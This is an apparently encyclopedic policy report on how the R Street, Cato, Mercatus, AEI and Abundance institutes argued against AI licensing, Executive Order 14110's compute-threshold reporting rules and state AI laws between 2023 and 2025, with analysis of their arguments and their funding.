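# Free-Market and Skeptical Think Tanks Against Frontier AI Regulation, 2023 to 2024

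## The think tanks and the proposals they opposed

In 2023 and 2024 several American think tanks argued against new federal controls on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. The main ones were the R Street Institute, the Cato Institute, the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and the Abundance Institute. They opposed licensing, under which a developer would need the government's permission before building or releasing a model. They also opposed much of the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, and they rejected the risk of human extinction as a basis for law. Their allies included the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market group in Washington, and Americans for Prosperity, an activist organisation created by the billionaire Charles Koch (DeSmog, *The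 Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show*, 2025).

### What they reacted to

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Five events over the following year set the agenda:

- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models.
- 16 May 2023: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asks a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for a federal licensing agency.
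- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- 8 September 2023: Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley publish a framework for AI legislation that includes licensing.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.

The think tanks replied quickly. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, was the most prolific author on this side, and his *Running List of My Research on AI, ML & Robotics Policy* gives dates for nearly everything he wrote. *Stop the AI Pause*, written with Brent Orrell and Chris Meserole, appeared on AEI's blog two weeks after the pause letter. Thierer published an essay on what Altman should say at the May hearing the day before it took place, and another, *Here Come the Code Cops*, on the day of the hearing. Altman called for licensing by "a new agency that licenses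 any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted in Wheeler, 2023). Within a day, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) objected that AI in health care and AI in transport differ too much for one regulator, according to ITIF's *Sudden Push to Require Licenses for Advanced AI Sparks Major Debate* (2023). Americans for Prosperity opposed licences the same week in *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*. CEI's Jessica Melugin challenged the industry insiders who had backed a pause, arguing in *We need to avoid a 'ready, fire, aim!' approach to AI regulation* (2023) that knowing a technology well does not make someone a good judge of what regulation can do to it.

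By September the two sides were meeting directly. The transcript of the Brookings Institution's webinar *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), held on 14 September, lists Thierer on a panel with Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto and Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety. The moderator, the economist Anton Korinek, did not share Thierer's views. A few months later, Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, called for strong oversight of the most advanced systems and for reporting requirements. Thierer sounded surprised by how far the debate had moved. "Nine months ago, I don't remember anybody proposing anything like this," he said in Digital Future Daily's *5 questions for Adam Thierer*, published the day after the panel.

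### The authors and their posts

Several of these people changed employers during or soon after this period, so their affiliations need dates. Thierer's is the one readers most often get wrong. R Street published his 2023 policy studies, but he had earlier been a senior research fellow at Mercatus and, before that, held posts at Cato and the Heritage Foundation. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* describes R Street as centre-right and pro-free-market.

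The main author at Cato was Jennifer Huddleston. Silicon Flatirons' *Jennifer Huddleston* lists her as a senior fellow in technology policy. She had earlier written a 2018 law review article with Thierer and Ryan Hagemann on "soft law", the guidance, standards and codes of conduct that steer an industry without binding it.

Matthew Mittelsteadt worked at Mercatus as a technologist on regulatory design, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, according to Mercatus Center's *Matt Mittelsteadt*. He is now at Cato, but he moved there only in February 2025, judging by the date on Cato Institute's *New Cybersecurity and AI Scholar Joins Cato* (2025). AHI, an institute on whose board Dean Ball sat, announced that Ball would leave the Hoover Institution to join Mittelsteadt at Mercatus at the start of April 2024, five months after Biden signed the order. Ball later advised the White House on AI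 and then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Dean Woodley Ball*.

AEI's writers on AI regulation came from different fields. James Pethokoukis writes on economic growth and runs the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, for which he interviewed Thierer. Gary Schmitt works on national security and the constitution. Shane Tews works on technology policy, and in June 2023 she and Thierer sat on a panel about whether the country needed a new AI regulator. Technology Liberation Front (2023) posted a video of the panel.

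The Abundance Institute is the youngest of the five. Its founder, Chris Koopman, had earlier helped launch the Center for Growth and Opportunity (CGO) at Utah State University, according to the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*. Neil Chilson, a lawyer, computer scientist and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, also moved from CGO to the institute. He was still at CGO on 17 November 2023, when he and Thierer criticised the executive order in Bloomberg Government's *Overregulating AI Will Disrupt Markets and Discourage Competition*. A 2024 conference biography, BBB National Programs' *Neil Chilson*, lists him at both organisations. By the spring of 2025 he was the Abundance Institute's head of AI policy, according to the biography he gave Congress, *About Neil* (2025). Taylor Barkley, the institute's director of public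 policy, wrote *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (May 2024) with Thierer and Nirit Weiss-Blatt. "Technopanic" is Thierer's word for an intense public and political reaction to a new technology that he considers out of proportion.

Thierer's name appears on work from three of the five institutes. When an R Street paper and an Abundance Institute paper agree, he may have written both, so they may not be independent judgements.

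### Permissionless innovation and the 1997 precedent

These think tanks share a belief in permissionless innovation, the principle that people may build and release new technology without asking first, and that the law should deal with harms as they appear. The rival precautionary principle would restrict a technology until someone has shown it to be safe. The two principles differ on who carries the burden of proof and when the law acts. Ex ante rules, such as licences, apply before any harm occurs, while ex post rules, such as liability suits and fraud prosecutions, punish or compensate for it afterwards.

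Supporters of the permissive default argue that nobody can list in advance what people will do with a general-purpose technology. They conclude that an agency that must approve each use will block some good ones, and that the public will never notice the loss because those products were never built. In their view, mistakes in the market are visible, and firms, users and courts can correct them. Thierer takes the underlying idea from Virginia Postrel's book *The Future and Its Enemies*, which contrasts "dynamists", who accept an uncertain and messy future, with "stasists", who want to preserve the present or steer towards one chosen future. In the interview with Digital Future Daily, he said he preferred to "allow trial and error to work its magic", and he complained that his opponents at Brookings could not show conclusively how their fears would come about.

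That complaint is more about the burden of proof than about AI. Regulation that has to wait for conclusive evidence will rarely come before the harm, but few products would ever ship if their developers first had to prove conclusively that they were safe. Trial and error also works only if people survive the error and can work out what caused it. A chatbot that invents legal citations easily meets both conditions. The two sides' underlying disagreement was about whether the worst harms people feared from frontier models would meet them too.

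The argument relies heavily on history. Americans for Prosperity opened its *News round-up* on Biden's order with Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian dictator, who in 1983 made citizens seek police permission to own a typewriter. The University of Utah article on the Abundance Institute mentions past warnings that cycling caused appendicitis and that radio softened the brain. These examples were picked because the fears were silly. They leave out asbestos and leaded petrol, where the people who worried early were right.

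The more serious precedent is the *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, a policy statement with no legal force of its own that the Clinton administration issued in July 1997. It held that the private sector should lead the development of the internet, that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online commerce, and that any necessary laws should be simple and predictable. Thierer and his colleagues wanted the same approach for AI. They saw the framework as permissionless innovation made official policy by a Democratic president, and they cite America's later dominance of the internet industry as evidence that it worked.

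American dominance is real, but it is harder to say how much of it the framework caused. The United States also had deep venture capital, a huge home market and decades of public research money, including Defense Department funding for Arpanet. The government also intervened in the 1990s internet more than the argument implies. The Clinton administration spent years trying to control strong encryption, a fight Thierer himself recalls as the "Crypto Wars", and in 1998 Congress passed a children's privacy law that websites must follow whether or not a child has been harmed. The precedent supports light regulation of online trade more than of AI models whose critics worried about misuse in weapons or cyberattacks, which the framework was not written to address.

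### Where they differed

The think tanks agreed on the default for quite different reasons. One was a libertarian objection to state power as such, which would stand even if licensing cost the economy nothing. When Americans for Prosperity cited the typewriter law, its complaint was about the police, and it warned that governments would use AI as an occasion to take more power. Thierer shares this worry. He told TIME that stopping unlicensed developers from training frontier systems would require "Orwellian" surveillance, and he called the proposals as a whole a "war on computation".

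A second strand is about growth and competition, and evidence could settle its claims. In their Bloomberg Government article, Chilson and Thierer argued that accumulated rules punish small developers. They cited an EU estimate that certain provisions of its AI Act could cost a developer €193,000 to €330,000 initially and €71,400 a year afterward. Such sums could hurt a start-up but are small for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars or more on a single training run, so the figure is a better argument against broad rules for all AI than against rules for frontier models alone.

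Some think tank authors did support a role for the state. The Mercatus Center lists a policy brief by Mittelsteadt on rethinking critical infrastructure policy for "targeted AI regulation". Even Chilson and Thierer allowed for "reasonable safety rules" depending on the use, since a self-driving car and an Instagram caption carry different risks, though they preferred internal audits by firms or self-regulatory bodies to government mandates. By March 2025, the Abundance Institute wanted to keep the federal AI Safety Institute as a depoliticised part of the government's standards agency, renamed the AI Standards Institute (Chilson and Smith, 2025, *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). Chilson and Smith also argued that a model poses no inherent risk to consumers until somebody applies it to a purpose. People who want to regulate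 frontier models disagree, because they see a dangerous capability as a reason to act before anyone uses it.

### Who paid for the work

An argument can be sound regardless of who funded it, and public records contain too little information to connect a particular paper with a particular donor. American charities file yearly tax returns but need not publish their donors' names. Companies need not disclose their donations to charities either, as Common Dreams (2013) noted in an article on Google's giving.

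The Cato Institute's unaudited *Fiscal Year 2024 Financial Results* reports operating revenue of $79.7 million from April 2023 to March 2024. Individuals gave $63.2 million, foundations $3.0 million, and corporations $1.27 million, or about 1.6 per cent of the total. The institute takes no government money.

R Street is much smaller and also refuses government money, according to its *About R Street*. ProPublica's tax data show 2023 revenue of $11.0 million, nearly all of it from contributions. R Street's largest foundation donor on record is the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, which is unexpected for a free-market group. Grantable's *R Street Institute*, which compiles tax filings, lists $7.1 million from Hewlett between 2020 and 2024. InfluenceWatch classes Hewlett as left-leaning and calculates that left-leaning foundations supplied 26 per cent of R Street's contributions from 2012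 to 2017.

Koch money has a longer history at Cato and Mercatus, both of which Charles Koch helped to found or fund, according to InfluenceWatch's *Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation*. The evidence for 2023 and 2024 is less complete. Charles Koch Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for 2023 lists $1.2 million to CGO, where Chilson then worked, and $17.4 million to the George Mason University Foundation, but does not specify which part of the university the money was for. Mercatus is at George Mason, so some of it may have gone there. The return does not list Mercatus, Cato, AEI or R Street by name, but they could have received Koch money from other sources. Stand Together Trust, which shares directors with the foundation, spent $157.4 million in 2023, and the summary in ProPublica's *Stand Together Trust* does not break that down by recipient. Chilson had earlier led technology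 policy and related grant-making at Stand Together, the Koch philanthropic network, according to Stand Together's *Neil Chilson*.

Among technology firms, Google discloses the most. Google (2025) lists the groups that receive the "most substantial" contributions from its US policy team, including all five institutes and CEI. The list also includes the Brookings Institution, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for American Progress. It covers 2025 and gives no amounts, so it does not show what each group received in 2023 or 2024. Some of these ties are old, though. Tech Transparency Project's *Google and the Koch Network* counted at least 32 policy groups and universities that had taken money from both Google and the Koch network since 2010, including Mercatus and CEI. In *Google Has Made Some Generous Contributions to Climate Change Deniers* (2019), a Guardian story republished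 by Mother Jones, Google said that funding a group does not mean endorsing its whole agenda.

The industry was divided over what it wanted from Washington. A 2024 news report, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, described a loose campaign against strict safety rules led by IBM and Meta, with Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Charles Koch also involved. But OpenAI's chief executive had asked the Senate for the same licensing that the think tanks opposed.

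## The argument against AI licences, and what they asked Congress to do instead

### What the licensing proposals contained

Sam Altman's licensing proposal was less specific than the debate it started. He asked the Senate for an agency, either American or global, that could grant a licence and "take that license away", according to the news outlet Cheddar. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) was more cautious, asking the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", which he did not define. Under registration, the government would only learn that a model exists, but under licensing it could also refuse permission.

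The one-page framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley released in September went further, proposing an independent oversight body to run a licensing system. The licensing requirement would cover companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

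The most detailed case for licences appeared in July 2023, two months before the Brookings panel. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) compared a licence to deploy a frontier model with the approval that a drug needs before sale. They thought a deployment licence might come too late, because thieves could steal a model before its release, and a company might use a model internally for months or never release it. So they also considered a licence to develop frontier models and pointed to two American rules of this kind. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

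Anderljung and colleagues, however, thought licences made sense only for the highest-risk activities, and only where other rules looked inadequate. They wrote that requiring licences for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

### Expertise

Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer published their objection, *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, on 5 June 2023, before either of those documents appeared. They wrote the essay for the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group. The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, decides whether a new medicine may go on sale.

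Chilson and Thierer started from the premise that agencies exist to specialise. An agency therefore has no advantage over Congress when the relevant knowledge is easy to find, and when problems have little in common, Congress does better to send each one to an agency that already knows the field. They granted that AI has a common core of technical knowledge, but argued that a regulator mostly needs judgement about uses, and that the risks of AI in policing or transport have little to do with its risks in music or gaming. Dozens of agencies, they said, already have that judgement. They argued that an agency with power over every use of AI would regulate the whole economy and become a "shadow legislator" in place of Congress.

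This argument works well against the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which put GPT-4 and facial recognition under one body, but much less well against frontier licences. A regulator that licensed only frontier models would deal with a handful of developers and a fairly narrow set of questions, such as whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Those questions belong to the technical core that Chilson and Thierer conceded, and a car-safety agency has no special knowledge of them.

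Their list of existing powers has the same gap. They counted 2.1 million civilian federal workers and more than 430 departments, and noted that several safety agencies can recall defective products. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission and was no ally of theirs, also thought existing law covered chatbots, the Washington Examiner (2023) reported. But most of these powers apply to products on the market or to how a company treats its customers. A recall cannot retrieve a model that thieves have copied, and it does not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Anderljung and colleagues wanted development licences for those cases.

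Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, a group of Stanford lawyers and computer scientists outside the free-market camp, raised a harder version of the objection in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They asked what a licensing body would test. Tests before sale work best when they imitate real use, as crash tests imitate real crashes. A general-purpose model has no single use, so the regulator would have to write a standard without knowing what people would do with the model. It would also have to decide which of a developer's frequent updates required a new licence. Licensing would be easy to evade, because the software and published designs for building models are available worldwide. The group also advised against a new "super-regulator", partly because it might draw technical staff away from agencies that already had too few.

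Testing for a short list of dangerous capabilities would avoid some of this, since an examiner can look for a specific danger without foreseeing every use. Such testing would not prevent evasion, though.

In *An FDA for AI*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) reached a similar position by studying approval regulation, in which a product's licence depends on experiments that the government requires. They found that frontier AI fits this model badly because the product is hard to define, many different actors are involved in building and using it, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, and a risk may spread from one place to another. But they were criticising approval "simplistically applied", and they expected better tests and experience with other AI rules to ease some of these problems. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that cites their work, still recommends "earnest consideration"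 of approval regulation once the groundwork is in place.

The academics Carpenter and Ezell shared many of the think tanks' doubts about whether licensing could work in 2023. They concluded that testing should improve first, while Chilson and Thierer concluded that the idea should be dropped.

### Capture and the cost to smaller developers

The other main objection was regulatory capture, the tendency of an agency to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. Chilson and Thierer thought the danger was greatest when an agency regulates only one industry, because the agency and the established firms both want to avoid disruption. Firms that help to write the first rules can also raise their rivals' costs. Chilson and Thierer pointed to the May 2023 hearing, where they wrote that Altman was "chummy" with the senators, and where Senator Dick Durbin summed up the companies' message as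 "Stop me before I innovate again!"

Matthew Mittelsteadt, then at the Mercatus Center, told the Washington Examiner that a new agency would be extremely costly for start-ups, which might lack the time or cash for the legal process. The Examiner also paraphrased him as saying that licences could be "immensely limiting" for open-source developers, whose work was quickly catching up with that of Google and OpenAI.

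Evidence from other licensed industries gives this some support. Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $985 million to bring a new drug to market, and a study that found makers of new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established companies. Much of a drug's cost comes from clinical trials, which have no close equivalent in AI, so the figure is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

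Anderljung and colleagues, who defended licensing, acknowledged that regulation can increase the power of incumbents and that an agency without enough expertise is easier to capture. Their remedies included a waiting period before former regulators could work for the industry, and subsidies to help smaller developers comply. A high threshold for requiring a licence would probably help more than either, because start-ups that build apps on somebody else's model would not need one, and companies that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford the legal costs of compliance.

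Open-weight developers publish a model's trained parameters for anyone to run or modify. A licence that requires a developer to guard its model against theft makes little sense if the developer plans to give the model away. Such a rule could end the open release of frontier models, so Mittelsteadt's warning still applies to open release even if the law exempts every small company.

The simplest version of the capture argument also implies that leading companies will keep asking for licences, but OpenAI stopped. In May 2025 Altman told senators that America should "keep doing the things that have worked for so long". Fortune (2025) described this testimony as "worlds away" from what he had told them in 2023. If he had wanted licences mainly as a barrier to rivals, he probably would not have given them up so easily, though he may just have adjusted to a new government. Companies can also capture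 policy by preventing regulation, which the June 2023 essay does not discuss.

### Audits

Most licensing proposals rely on some kind of audit, and Chilson and Thierer doubted that an audit of an algorithm could give a definite answer. An accountant can check whether a ledger adds up, they argued, but no science can rank the values that an algorithm trades off, such as privacy, accuracy and safety. Developers also update their systems weekly or even daily, so an audit could be out of date before the auditor finished it. Each formal sign-off would also give opponents of AI another chance to cause delay.

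The comparison with accounting is weaker than it looks. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of American auditors, expected to find deficiencies in 40 per cent of the 2022 audits it reviewed, according to Guha and colleagues at Stanford. But the law still requires financial audits, and research suggests that the board's inspections have improved them. Guha and colleagues suggested a similar overseer for independent AI auditors, as well as a system for reporting AI incidents, which they thought the government could run with limited technical capacity.

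The clash of values matters more in some audits than in others. In a statement for a Senate hearing in September 2023, Hodan Omaar of ITIF wrote that auditors can measure how often an algorithm makes errors, but that nobody can reduce fairness to a fixed function. The Senate Commerce Committee published her statement in the official hearing record, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Testing whether a model gives useful help with a bioweapon looks more like counting errors than like judging fairness. But such tests were immature in 2023, and Anderljung and colleagues admitted that the field lacked a "robust, comprehensive suite of evaluation methods". That is a better argument against immediate licensing than the one about ledgers.

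Chilson and Thierer did not object to voluntary audits. But it is hard to see why an audit too subjective for the law to require would be informative when a company commissions it.

### The alternative they put to Congress

Nobody from the five think tanks testified at that September hearing, but Thierer and Cato's Jennifer Huddleston both sent statements, which the Senate Commerce Committee printed in an appendix. Thierer wanted policy to focus on how AI systems perform, not how developers design them. He argued that agencies should use their existing powers, such as product recalls and the law against unfair and deceptive practices, and that the courts could deal with unforeseen harms. He also praised the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He wrote that Congress should not add licences "until we have exhausted these other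 existing solutions", but did not explain how Congress would know when they had been exhausted.

Huddleston wrote mainly about labels. A law that made every product disclose its use of AI would cover spellcheckers and search engines, and people would soon stop reading a warning that appeared on nearly everything. She was also more open to regulation than Thierer, accepting rules aimed at specific harms or applications "certain or highly likely to be catastrophic or irreversible". Advocates of frontier licences worry about such harms too, so they disagree with her largely about how likely a catastrophe must be before regulation is justified.

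Thierer (2024) went beyond urging restraint in his 4 June testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*, and proposed an "AI Opportunity Agenda". Congress would make all federal departments, 439 by his count, review their existing rules for outdated policies that held AI back and for gaps that Congress could fill with targeted remedies. He also wanted the country to attract more foreign engineers, and warned that if "fear-based policies" slowed American AI, "then China wins". The agenda's most consequential item was a moratorium on new AI rules.

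### The learning-period moratorium

Thierer had described the moratorium in an R Street essay of 29 May 2024, which he attached to his testimony. He counted more than 700 AI proposals in Congress and the states. Colorado had just enacted a broad AI law, and California was considering a bill on frontier models. During a "learning period", whose length the essay did not specify, Congress would block licensing schemes, open-ended liability for algorithms and any new general-purpose AI regulator. It would also preempt, or override with federal law, state and local rules that interfered with a national market. Existing civil rights and consumer protection law would still apply, and states would keep authority over some traditional fields, including insurance and education.

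Thierer's precedents were the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which limited taxes on internet access and online commerce, and a 2004 law that held back federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight. Congress made the tax moratorium permanent in 2016, so opponents could reasonably wonder whether a learning period for AI would end.

The idea made slow progress at first. When a bipartisan House task force reported on AI in December 2024, Thierer's main concern was that it had not properly addressed the patchwork of state laws (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2024, *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI's Report*). On 3 April 2025, he put the proposal to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's working group on data privacy (Thierer, 2025, *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). In May the House passed a ten-year moratorium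 as part of the budget bill, H.R. 1, and Thierer testified to a House subcommittee the same week.

The 2024 proposal would have restrained Washington as well as the states, but the clause in H.R. 1 stopped only states and their cities and counties from enforcing AI laws, as Frazier and Thierer (2025) explained in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. Thierer wrote in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* that states could still pass rules that did not single out AI. He now counted more than 1,000 AI measures across the country. In his House testimony, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, he warned that American developers risked getting squeezed between European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of state and local mandates.

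The Senate removed the clause on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Opponents had argued that a freeze would stop states from protecting their residents while Congress did nothing. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* gives the example of Tennessee, the first state to protect musicians from unauthorised AI copies of their voices, and adds that state laws provide early models for other policymakers. This is a problem for supporters of a learning period, because a freeze on state laws would remove the most obvious source of evidence about which AI rules work.

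Thierer (2025) kept pressing in September 2025, telling a House Judiciary subcommittee in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* that Congress needed to act promptly. Before Congress did, President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. The same day, Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, complained of a Congress "seemingly unable to act" on AI itself. An executive order alone cannot override state law, so the moratorium still needed legislation. In autumn 2026, preemption still existed only in draft bills.

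Thierer's part in this is better documented than most think tank influence. R Street Institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, an extract from a press report, credits him with proposing a moratorium the year before, and he sent the idea to the relevant House committee weeks before the vote. This shows that he had the idea early and had access to people who could use it, but not that he changed anyone's vote. Senator Ted Cruz, who championed the moratorium in the Senate, had put a statement into the September 2023 record that compared fear of AI with old panics over typewriters and weaving machines, much as Thierer does. Cruz also wrote that he had been warning since 2016 against giving up the lead in AI to China, so he and Thierer seem to have already agreed.

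### The return of approval before release

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems for testing before deployment and would penalise those who did not, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. Testers would look for risks of weaponisation and loss of control. The energy secretary would then use the results to develop a permanent evaluation system, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

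The design avoids much of what Chilson and Thierer attacked in 2023. It covers advanced systems instead of every high-risk use, and it gives the work to an existing department whose laboratories have long experience with nuclear weapons. The objections about immature tests and open-weight models still apply. In 2026 the idea of FDA-style approval also resurfaced inside the Trump administration, only months after the president ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws.

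## The argument against Executive Order 14110 and its compute thresholds

### What the order required

Executive Order 14110 did not create a licence for AI. Its main demand on private companies, in section 4.2, was for information. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), the Commerce Department had 90 days to require reports from two groups:

- Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to develop one, had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how they protected the training process and the weights, and the results of safety tests.
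- Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. Nobody can measure those abilities before a model exists, so the order also set compute thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Until Commerce wrote its own definitions, the reporting duty would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The threshold for a computing cluster was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations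 per second in one data centre.

A common rule of thumb puts training FLOP at about 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct the model. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

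6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is a little over a third of the threshold. Training a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just above the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, it would take 9.6 × 10^25, so a developer near the line could avoid reporting by training on slightly less data. A cluster at the order's threshold for clusters could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full theoretical speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40 per cent.

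### The Defense Production Act

The order required these reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Presidents typically use it to have government orders filled first, and sometimes to pay for new factory capacity. The think tanks objected that Biden was regulating an industry with a law meant to encourage production.

They put this case to a House Oversight subcommittee on 21 March 2024, at a hearing that the Republican majority called *White House Overreach on AI*. Thierer (2024) told members that the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head". He quoted a letter from twenty state attorneys general, who complained that the order was "not about encouraging the production of anything". Huddleston (2024), testifying for Cato, argued that even people who liked the policy should worry about a president making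 it without Congress. She cited Gary Schmitt's *The Use and Abuse of the Defense Production Act*, which AEI published four days after Biden signed the order.

Chilson (2024), the Abundance Institute's witness, made the fullest legal argument in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. He noted that the order cited the Defense Production Act without naming the provision it relied on, which he thought was most likely section 705. Governments mostly use that section, he said, to survey the country's industrial base so that they know where to expand production. He argued that section 4.2 of the order would not expand production, and that its main products would be "reams of filings" and a precedent for presidents to regulate the economy on their own.

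Section 705 of the Act supports a reasonable reply. It lets the president demand reports and records needed to administer the Act, and it expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. A survey of which developers are training the largest models, and how well they guard those models against theft, fits that description fairly well. Safety-test results are harder to fit, although a military that depends on commercial AI has some interest in its reliability. Commerce relied on section 705 when it proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024, but it never finalized the rule, and no court decided the question.

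Chilson's other legal objections were weaker. He said that Congress was considering 78 AI bills and that the president could not usurp its decision. But pending bills do not repeal an existing statute, so this objection works only if the Act gave no authority. He also argued that the Act is for emergencies and that there was no emergency, because AI had developed over decades and America already led. But he himself described surveys as the usual use of section 705, and those surveys do not need an emergency.

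His worry about an open-ended obligation was better founded. The order called for reports on an "ongoing" basis, and a law about supplying the armed forces is an odd foundation for permanent oversight of AI. All three witnesses thought Congress should decide AI policy, though none asked it to set up permanent oversight.

### Checking the testimony against the order

Some testimony overstated what section 4.2 required. Huddleston said that the order required developers of high-risk products to "submit to government run 'red teaming'", meaning tests in which people attack a system to find its flaws. In fact, the order called for companies to report the results of tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and, until that guidance existed, the results of any tests they had already run themselves for certain dangers. A separate section directed the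 Energy Department to build tools for evaluating models, but it did not oblige anyone to hand over a model.

Chilson's description, "government-established red-team testing regimes", was more accurate. The attorneys general had written that companies would have to "conduct various tests". That was wrong for the interim period, but it was a possible reading of what would follow once NIST had finished its guidance.

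Thierer said that the order treated new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent". That phrase fits a licensing requirement better than a reporting requirement, because a company above the compute threshold could train and release its model without waiting for approval.

The witnesses did not reject the whole order. Chilson thought it was strongest where it covered the government's own use of AI, and Thierer called some provisions reasonable.

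### Guidance that hardens into rules

Most of the order consisted of instructions to federal agencies. Chilson counted 136 deliverables, including 32 guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations. Much of the guidance would be voluntary, but he warned companies against ignoring it.

Chilson explained that the Federal Trade Commission can sue a company for deception if it falsely claims to follow a standard. In data-security cases, the commission also uses established best practices to decide whether a company that suffered a breach had acted unfairly. Courts might treat NIST's testing standards as the level of care a developer owes the public, so a developer that departed from them could lose a negligence case. The order's definition of AI would spread these effects widely, because it covered far more than chatbots. Chilson cited the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who thought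 it probably included financial software from the 1980s. The definition came from a 2020 law on research spending, where its breadth had done no harm.

This account of how soft law works is plausible, but it creates a problem for the think tanks' own alternative, which was to have courts and consumer-protection agencies deal with harms after the fact. To decide whether a developer was negligent, a court needs some idea of what a careful developer does, and a published testing standard is one of the better places to find it. Thierer had praised NIST's voluntary risk framework, which courts and agencies could use in the same way. The objection is stronger against the number of documents, since a small software company could hardly follow all of them.

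Thierer observed in a footnote that a different president could change the order "with the stroke of a pen". Ten months later a new president revoked it, before it had been in effect long enough to show who was right.

### Regulating uses instead of models

The Abundance Institute argued that even a lawful reporting rule would have targeted the wrong thing. Six days after the hearing, it filed a comment with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that the order had asked to study open-weight models. In *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, Chilson and Whitehair (2024) argued that every risk the agency had listed would arise from how people use a model. Nobody can foresee all those uses, so a regulator looking only at the model has to guess. The types of harm, however,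 change slowly. Fraud, injury and discrimination are already illegal, and the law can punish the person responsible whether the model was open or closed.

Chilson and Whitehair compared AI with electricity. Governments regulate power stations and transmission lines because of the dangers and economics of generating and moving power. They do not restrict generation to prevent house fires caused by bad wiring, because electricians' licences, product recalls and liability law deal with that. Chilson and Whitehair argued that rules for AI models should likewise cover only the direct risks of developing them, which they expected to be smaller than those of generating electricity.

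The electricity analogy works for most uses of AI. A bank that discriminates with a chatbot should face the same law as one that discriminates with a spreadsheet. But a more capable model can give its users new abilities, while electricity is the same whether it comes from a large power station or a small one. A utility can also cut off a dangerous customer, but a developer cannot take back an open-weight model once it is released. Punishing misuse after the fact also does little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

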